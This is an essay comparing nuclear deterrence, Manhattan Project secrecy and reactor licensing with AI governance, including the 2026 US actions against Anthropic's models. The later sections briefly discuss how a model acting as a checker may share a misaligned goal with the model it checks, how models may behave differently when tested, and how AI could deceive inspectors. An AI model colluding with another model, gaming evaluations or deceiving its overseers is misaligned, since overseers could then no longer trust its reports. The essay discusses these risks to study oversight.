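| Situation | Notice | Decide in time | Stop it | q | Average value of trying |
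|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything favours the saboteur | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.9 |
| Progress is hidden | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 | +1.5 |
| Computing is also dispersed | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.44 | +3.4 |
| The danger line is also unclear | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 | +4.9 |

Only the first row deters anyone. If the three steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs a probability of more than 87%.

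The result also depends heavily on B and C. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the prize as something close to world domination. If B is 100 and C is still 5, q must exceed 95% for deterrence to work. A prize that large gives other countries a reason to sabotage a project, but it also makes the project's owner harder to deter.

C may be smaller than it looks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the think tank RAND, that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or a rival disables it, so it loses little extra by trying. With B = 10 and C = 1, q must exceed 91%. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because a state that halts one dangerous project can still use its chips and staff for something else.

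A rival could raise C by threatening things other than the AI project, such as power grids or military bases. That would be deterrence by punishment. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need such threats because sabotage alone is likely to delay a project rather than stop it. He also expects such threats to be much more likely to lead to war.

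Fear of the rival raises B. If success would also spare a state a 50% chance of losing 10 to a rival's superintelligence, B is effectively 15, and q must exceed three quarters. Supporters of MAIM could reply that each state can sabotage the other's project, so each has less to fear from the other.

Without threats, the danger of losing control of a superintelligence may not make governments cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins every country. In this race, a government suffers as much from its rival's accident as from its own, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. Holding back doesn't protect it from ruin, whereas under MAD a government could usually expect to avoid destruction by not attacking.

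This result depends on the assumption that the rival will press ahead regardless. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of finishing first. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the United States and China are already committed to racing.

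### Seeing a rival's progress

In August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, and within days American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive debris. Some senior officials still refused to believe the American monopoly was over, according to *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a November 2025 Modern War Institute essay by Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics. Rehman expects there to be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments may not agree that it has arrived until some time afterwards.

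The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic bomb only after it was tested in 1949. The delay was tolerable because the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States with one bomb. Under MAIM, a rival has to discover an AI project before it succeeds.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is easier to hide. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though the company worked openly. A company that tried to hide a similar advance would be harder to track.

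OpenAI's sudden gains in text prediction are newer evidence for Arnold's point. They began in February 2026, but the public did not learn how large they were until November. Chinese intelligence may have known sooner, but that nine-month delay is longer than some of the research speed-ups that MAIM is supposed to interrupt.

Dispersed work is harder to monitor and stop. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. The largest training runs still need enormous data centres, which makes them easier to sabotage. If that changes, or if companies learn to protect their projects well, threats of sabotage milder than missile attacks will stop working. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would then depend on missile attacks alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

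The danger line is perhaps the hardest part to define, because AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The leading companies already rely on AI for part of their research, and few people could say when such help would become an intelligence recursion.

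Poor information also produces false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence this year, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. They will raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of cases and a false one in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three will be false. Arnold gives the example of a Chinese purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service that Washington mistakes for a bid for dominance. Petrov's superiors could wait for more evidence, but a government that takes MAIM seriously may think it cannot wait.

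Better spying would help, but it is also risky because, as Arnold points out, a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

### The RAND critics and the reply

Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the other RAND objections. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack. Worst of all, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", each government would watch the other with near paranoia and be ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

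Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments that fear a rival's superintelligence will think about attacking it with or without a written doctrine, and that agreed stages of escalation are safer than improvising. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world at peace. It is less convincing against Rehman and colleagues' worry about instability, because a government that adopts MAIM will prepare attacks, train people to carry them out and look for reasons to launch them.

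Hendrycks and Khoja also think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an early response to MAIM by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, objected that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, whoever the saboteur is.

That is true of the calculation above, where q is the same for an anonymous attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a country can use early, limited sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival knows who did it and why. Otherwise the rival may blame the wrong country, or think a damaged training run was bad luck.

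Defenders of deterrence by sabotage reply that a threat can deter even when the line that would trigger it is unclear. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. But it is harder to tell when a vague warning applies to AI development. An attack on a power grid has victims and obvious effects, while a company that lets AI do more of its research harms nobody at first and has good commercial reasons for doing it.

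Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also hope that the threat of sabotage will push governments towards inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state needs to see a rival's progress to make the threat credible, but needs the threat to get the rival to allow inspections.

Rehman's November essay raises further differences. The United States has not said whether an attack on a private AI laboratory would count as an attack on the country. A superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might pursue its own goals. The bombing of Hiroshima changed the balance of power overnight, but AI may take years to do so, as electricity did.

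He also doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. It may help one side find the other's submarines, but it can also help the other side hide them and produce convincing decoys. If nuclear forces remain safe from attack, superintelligence is less valuable, and MAIM becomes easier to achieve and less necessary.

### How likely is MAIM?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the dispute. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China has to decide what to do, and multiplies three probabilities:

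- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
- If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: 60%.
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent, but they are useful because critics can say which one they reject. Mazarr would lower the first probability. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side will face a single moment of defeat. He also finds that officials in Washington and Beijing do not yet think in these terms. The sudden improvement in OpenAI's models in 2026 is slight evidence against his view that progress will be gradual.

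*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mainly gives reasons to doubt that threats to sabotage AI projects would work as a deterrent. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the paper does not rule out such deterrence, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might frighten a government as much.

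Sabotage could also become common without deterring anyone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single round of the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other, although their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China also regularly sabotage each other's projects. This slows both sides down, but he has not yet seen a game in which it stopped AI development.

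### Alternatives that drop the threat

Several later proposals still aim to avoid war but drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr suggests that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, stay close to the frontier and protect its data centres and infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, likewise calls for the United States to become better at withstanding AI-enabled attacks, and is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War.

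These plans work against MAIM because protected data centres are harder to sabotage. That is good if the main danger is a war over AI, but bad if the main danger is that someone builds a superintelligence nobody can control. People who disagree about MAIM often disagree about which of these dangers to fear more. Delaney also asks how much it matters to them that one country might dominate the future.

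Another option is to make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States show that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample other countries. But Delaney notes that a promise made beforehand would be hard to enforce against a country that had become too strong for anyone to punish.

Abecassis would keep deterrence but set a much earlier threshold for action. Governments would act against the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to see than automated research. Governments would then be more likely to notice and decide in time. An earlier threshold would also stop a great deal of harmless AI, so governments would have to be much more frightened than they are now to accept it.

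### What deterrence theory still offers

Rehman finds nuclear deterrence theory richer than any other body of strategic thought and recommends that people working on AI borrow from it selectively. Its vocabulary of stability is probably the most useful part. A situation has crisis stability if neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability if neither would gain much by building more weapons. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the strategist Thomas Schelling was particularly concerned with how states behave at the point where they might first use nuclear weapons.

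Proposals that fall under "deterrence" can have opposite effects on crisis stability. An inspection system that gives six months' warning of a dangerous project improves stability, because a government has time to investigate an alarm before acting on it, whereas a better plan for attacking data centres may reduce it.

Abecassis also draws on general deterrence theory for a checklist of seven conditions, which applies to any threat:

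| Condition | Nuclear attack under MAD | Superintelligence under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the harm without crossing the line | The attack is the line | AI may become dangerous before research is fully automated |
| Others can see the line being crossed | Satellites, radar and the explosions | Mostly through spies or voluntary disclosure |
| Both sides understand where the line is | Yes, for a large attack | Automation is a matter of degree |
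| The threatening side is able to act | Submarines survive | Sabotage may only cause delay |
| It is willing to act | Believable after an attack on its own cities, less so for an ally's | Doubtful against a nuclear power |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | No gain is worth the loss of one's cities | A lost project against possible dominance |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Leaders generally did | Governments may, but competing companies also make decisions |

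Deterrence does better on the checklist against attacks carried out with AI than against the development of AI. If one country used AI to shut down another's power grid, the victim would see the damage and could retaliate with weapons it already has, though it might struggle to prove who was responsible, as with any cyberattack. Mazarr wants the United States to keep many different ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect superintelligence to protect it from the consequences.

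## State secrecy in the Manhattan Project and private AI companies

Before a government can deter a rival or bargain with one, it has to control the technology on its own side. This was simple for the United States in the early Cold War because the federal government owned its nuclear weapons, the factories that made them and most of the important information about them. It does not own frontier AI models, but in 2026 it tried several ways of controlling them.

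### How the government controlled the bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army took it over in 1942 and put General Groves in charge. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 money. In June 1944 more than 125,000 people were working on it, almost one in every thousand people in the country. About 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers enriched uranium, and Hanford, Washington, where they made plutonium.

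Private companies ran most of the plants, but only as contractors. DuPont, for example, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government paid for everything, owned the plants and the material, and was the only customer.

Groves also compartmentalised knowledge, so people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium. This secrecy was sometimes dangerous. Water slows neutrons, so enriched uranium in water can start a chain reaction at a much smaller mass. The staff who handled it did not know this until physicists from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos warned them. Los Alamos was more open because its director, Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that scientists who couldn't talk to each other would work too slowly.

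Congress made much of this control permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The 1946 Act also defined a class of "restricted data", which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out at home, and stayed secret until the commission released it.

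### How much leaked

Scientists tried to keep nuclear research secret before the government took much interest in it. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and took out a secret patent on it the following year. After the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists not to publish related results. Katja Grace's study of these efforts, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), found that he kept many sensitive results out of the journals, but that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Its publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes. According to Ord, the paper came out on 22 April 1939, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later. *Scientists with a secret*, by Weart, finds that physicists took more than another year to censor themselves fairly completely.

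Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. He persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold results, including the finding that graphite is good at slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Secrecy may not fully explain why this error persisted. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, but nobody in Germany seems to have noticed.

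Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. A British official, John Cairncross, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941. In 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb, neither of which Soviet scientists had worked out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the material from spies at 10,000 typed pages in total.

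Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, so without spies the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. On those figures, spying shortened the monopoly by between a fifth and a third.

Secrecy also revealed information. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 Groves released an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to make clear what scientists could and couldn't discuss. The second version of the report left out a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised that the problem was important. By then Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb was possible at all.

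Meanwhile, secrecy kept many Americans from learning about the bomb or influencing policy on it. Moscow knew by early 1942 that the United States was working on a bomb, but Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 others on the project petitioned Truman not to use the bomb until Japan knew the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and Groves dismissed many of its signers.

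### What an AI company can keep secret

In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda says that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood before the first test that the bomb had no essential "secret". The physics was becoming common knowledge, and any determined country with enough resources could probably manage the engineering. He thinks AI is similar in some ways and different in others.

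As with the atomic bomb, the main ideas behind AI are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Companies keep the details of their data and training methods secret, and many also withhold the weights. Unlike the Soviet Union, which still had to produce plutonium after Klaus Fuchs passed it the bomb design, someone who steals a model's weights has a finished model.

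AI companies also have to sell what they are trying to protect. The United States never sold its atomic bombs, but anyone can pay to query a frontier model. A rival can collect the answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, fear of distillation is one reason the leading American companies don't publish the weights of even their older models. These companies have asked Congress to relax competition law so that they can cooperate against distillation. Chinese companies do publish their models' weights, and developers who want an open-weight model now usually start with a Chinese one.

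Ord uses the history of atomic spying to criticise a plan in which a leading AI developer would concentrate on making its AI more powerful and work out how to control it just before it became generally intelligent. The plan needs a long lead, but Ord expects that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough, leaving almost no time for safety work. He concludes that developers have to do safety research while they are making AI more powerful.

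He admits that the Soviet Union may have been a special case, because many educated people in the West sympathised with communism and spied without pay. But AI companies have other weaknesses. Their employees can leave for a competitor, and they don't work at isolated, guarded military sites. Rivals may also catch up without spying. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

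The failure of atomic secrecy is a good warning for AI because its causes are still present. Too many people have to know the secret, and rivals can discover much of it themselves. A plan that depends on one company or country keeping a secret lead for several years is probably a bad one. Secrecy can still delay rivals by some months, which may be useful if somebody has decided how to use the time.

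Some knowledge is also better shared. Klyman and Piliero write that the Americans shared the technology of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, who wants to find a similar safety technology for AI that a country would be glad for its competitors to use.

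### Private money and private ownership

People in Washington often invoke the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. Several participants at the FAS workshop objected that the comparison obscures the most important fact about AI today, which is that the US government is not the main builder. The government has neither central secrecy nor direct control over AI, so it cannot use them to manage the risks.

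The workshop's report treats huge spending as a similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI. It puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion in today's money and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, at least eight times as much. The gap is smaller but still large relative to the economy, since the bomb took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year and $400 billion is a little over 1% of GDP now. Congress could have stopped the bomb by refusing to pay for it, but it has no such control over the money AI companies get from investors and customers.

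The government is also a minor customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Legis1 reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Even if the department spent the full $200 million in one year, it would supply less than half a percent of that revenue.

Owning the bomb project gave the government several kinds of control at once. For AI it needs a separate substitute for each.

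| What the government could do in 1945 | Why it could | Possible substitute for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to build | It paid for all the work | Laws on how companies develop and test models |
| Decide who could have the product | It owned every bomb | Export controls or licences |
| Set the terms of use | It was the only customer | Terms in government contracts |
| Know how the work was going | The scientists worked for it | Agreements or laws that give officials early access |

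The think tank IAPS points out that AI companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. The companies may therefore know about a dangerous ability months before the government does, whereas in 1945 the government knew far more about the bomb than anyone outside it.

### Using contracts as a lever

The US government tested its power as a customer in February 2026. Anthropic had asked the Defense Department for contract exceptions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic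 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key part of the action, while an appeals court let the Defense Department keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. Some contractors became cautious, but members of the public signed up in large numbers. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in mid-February and had more than tripled by May. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing the government's business clearly did not cripple the company.

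No contractor in 1945 could have set conditions on how the Army used the bomb, and many of the scientists who signed Szilárd's petition lost their jobs. By contrast, private ownership of AI weakens the government's control over the technology but lets a company refuse a government that wants to misuse it. Whether this is good depends on whether the company or the government is behaving badly.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

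On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, runs the classified tests that determine which models are advanced enough to qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the voluntary arrangements might become compulsory in practice.

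On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It understood that officials had learned of a way to get round the models' safeguards, but it considered this a minor problem that other companies' models shared.

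The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the order treated merely using a model like receiving sensitive technology. Even so, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the government's position "facially plausible" in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, and said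 export controls can create a licensing regime in practice.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to get the models back the next day. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave in to pressure from the administration, confirming on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI's restriction lasted about two weeks.

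### Is the government taking control?

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system for AI models, which fairly describes how companies now release their best models in the United States. The government owned none of Anthropic and had bought almost nothing from it, yet it took the company's two best products off the market in an evening. The gap between state control of the bomb and private control of AI has narrowed since FAS held its workshop in February.

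But it has narrowed mainly when models are released. Private investors still decide which models to fund, and companies still decide how to train them. The June order did cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, but officials used it against two models already on sale. Officials may not know about a model that a company keeps to itself.

Export controls also worked because Anthropic keeps the weights of its models on servers it controls, so it could withdraw the models. That won't be true of every developer, so the controls are useful against the American companies that cooperate most easily but nearly useless against a Chinese company that publishes its models.

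Export controls can also cost American AI companies foreign sales, a risk the Manhattan Project did not face because it had no foreign customers. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign customers will hesitate to buy American AI if they think Washington can turn it off.

The law Congress passed in 1946 to make nuclear information secret was itself public, but in 2026 the rules for releasing AI models are secret, even though the models are on sale. De Mooy (2026) reported in August, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, that the White House would not publish its framework and that about 100 organisations had early access under undisclosed criteria. In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

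When rules are secret, a company can't easily tell what it has to do, and officials can more easily punish a company they dislike. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The institute, which favours limited government, worries that a president could use the same power against a model because of the political views it expresses. Courts might object to that, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution. Vagle wants any licensing system to include protections for speech either way.

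The nuclear precedent suggests that such a conflict could be awkward for the government. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had based on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Courts have not settled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional when officials apply it to private citizens.

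De Mooy thinks the government can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. Export officials have done this with encryption for decades, publishing the key length at which controls began but classifying their methods of assessment. For AI, she would have officials publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review. A company could release its model if the time limit passed without a decision, and could appeal if officials refused. These safeguards would need a firmer legal basis than the present arrangement, because an executive order cannot impose new duties on companies without a law behind it. Several bills before Congress could provide that basis. Until one passes, a president can tighten or abandon the system without anyone else's approval.

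## Reactor safety rules and liability applied to AI

Whichever bill Congress passes, someone will have to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Nuclear regulators have faced a similar question about reactors since the 1950s, and they have detailed methods for answering it and rules about who pays if the answer is wrong.

### How a reactor gets its licence

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States has the burden of showing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will be safe. It submits a safety analysis, often thousands of pages long, that describes the plant and works through a list of possible accidents. For example, the company has to show that if the largest cooling pipe suddenly breaks and a piece of safety equipment also fails, emergency cooling will still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C.

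Engineers also assume that some of their precautions will fail, so they put several barriers between the radioactive material and the public. The fuel is a ceramic that traps most of this material. It sits in sealed metal tubes, inside a thick steel vessel, inside a containment building. There are also plans to evacuate the surrounding area if all of these barriers fail.

A reactor licence applies to one design. The operator can alter the plant without permission only if the change would have at most a minimal effect on the chance or severity of an accident. Because the design changes little after approval, a long review is worthwhile. In 2020, the NRC finished a technical review of NuScale's small reactor design that had taken about three and a half years.

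### Putting numbers on the risk

In the early 1970s the American government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was. His team's 1975 report established a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and trace the paths that could follow, depending on which safety systems work or fail. They use the records of each system's parts to estimate how likely it is to fail, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in a damaged core.

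Under safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal allows about 5 deaths per 10 million people a year. Because these goals are hard to apply to machinery, the NRC also uses two engineering benchmarks. Serious core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of running a reactor, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000 years. The NRC treats these figures as guides to judgement, not strict legal limits.

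The results warrant some caution. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three meltdowns at Fukushima alone amount to one damaged core every 4,000 reactor-years, a rate two and a half times the American benchmark. Many of those reactors were old or badly designed, but the estimates also depend on analysts thinking of everything important that could go wrong.

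### Two pumps and two copies of a model

Analysts are especially likely to underestimate failures with a shared cause. Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times:

> 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that once in 1,000 times something disables both pumps at once, such as a flood or a mistake by the crew that maintains them. The chance of losing both becomes:

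> 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

This is about 1.1 in 1,000, or eleven times as high. If the plant needs its emergency pumps once every ten years, the chance of core damage from pump failure alone rises from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1.1 in 10,000, above the NRC's benchmark. A third identical pump would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

In some of the worst nuclear accidents and near misses, a shared cause disabled several safety systems at once. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for several emergency cooling systems that were meant to back each other up. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami left only one emergency diesel generator able to supply power.

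AI developers also use redundancy, such as having one model check another's code for anything dangerous. If the checker is a copy of the model that wrote the code, the two may share most of their faults, because they have the same weights. Suppose each fails on 1 task in 100, and half of those failures are shared. Then both fail on about 1 task in 200, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

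A checker from a different company would probably share fewer faults, but companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Unlike a pump, a model may also have learned to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and a copy checking its work may have learned the same goal and let the work through. A human reviewer or a simple program that blocks certain actions may therefore add more safety than another model, even if it makes more mistakes.

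### What AI lacks

Reactor licensing works partly because the NRC knows what it is licensing. An AI company can change a model's training, instructions or tools within days, and any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour. The model would be out of use before a three-year review ended. The American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, tries to address this by requiring a new review after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NRC has a similar rule for reactors, but it can compare a change with a list of accidents that engineers have already analysed, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

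Failure probabilities like those used for reactors would be hard to estimate for an AI model. A reactor has one purpose, while a model has millions of users who want different things from it, including some who are trying to make it misbehave. A pump fails more or less at random, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 is meaningful. An attacker who finds a wording that defeats a model's safeguards can use it every time and share it with others. For a similar reason, nuclear regulators leave sabotage out of their ordinary probability estimates and instead require guards who can fend off an attack of a specified size.

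Measuring rare failures takes a lot of testing, even when they are ordinary mistakes. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester must see it complete about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. That is feasible for short tasks, but not for a project that takes an AI agent several days. The result also applies only if the test resembles real use, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

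Engineers can calculate how water boils in a hot pipe, but they can't yet work out from a model's weights what it will do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

### Anthropic's risk reports

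Some AI companies do publish safety arguments, and Anthropic's are among the most detailed. In October 2025, as practice for obligations it expected to take on later, the company assessed the chance that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", whereas the NRC would want a numerical estimate.

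METR, the evaluation organisation, has reviewed several of these reports. One of them, from February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even after METR's reviewers had seen non-public material. The process had some effect, since METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

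In October 2026 METR reviewed a later report, in which Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

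In nuclear safety, limited capability to cause harm is a valid reason for having fewer protections. A small research reactor needs fewer than a power station because it contains much less radioactive material. But a research reactor stays small, while AI companies are trying to make each model more capable than the last. A power station's owner has to show that its safety systems work, and METR found the evidence for Anthropic's equivalent systems unconvincing.

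METR's review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR could criticise the report but could not delay a release, whereas the NRC can refuse a licence if it finds the evidence inadequate. The most detailed published safety case in the AI industry would probably fail as a reactor application, but AI developers also have to rule out the possibility that the system is deceiving its inspectors, which reactor operators have never had to do.

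### What might carry over

Several researchers still think that AI regulators can adapt many reactor safety practices. Most of the practices they want to borrow concern how people and institutions behave, and these depend less on physics than probabilistic risk assessment does.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which an AI developer would have to show that its work keeps certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Hatz, who includes the proposal in her review, describes this as a cornerstone of nuclear safety regulation. A regulator can shift the burden of proof to developers without knowing failure rates. Poor evidence then counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to fund better research. But a regulator that demanded reactor-quality evidence today would probably have to refuse every frontier model, and one that accepted much less would be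 relying on its own judgement. Companies that expect to be refused for lack of evidence will oppose affirmative safety.

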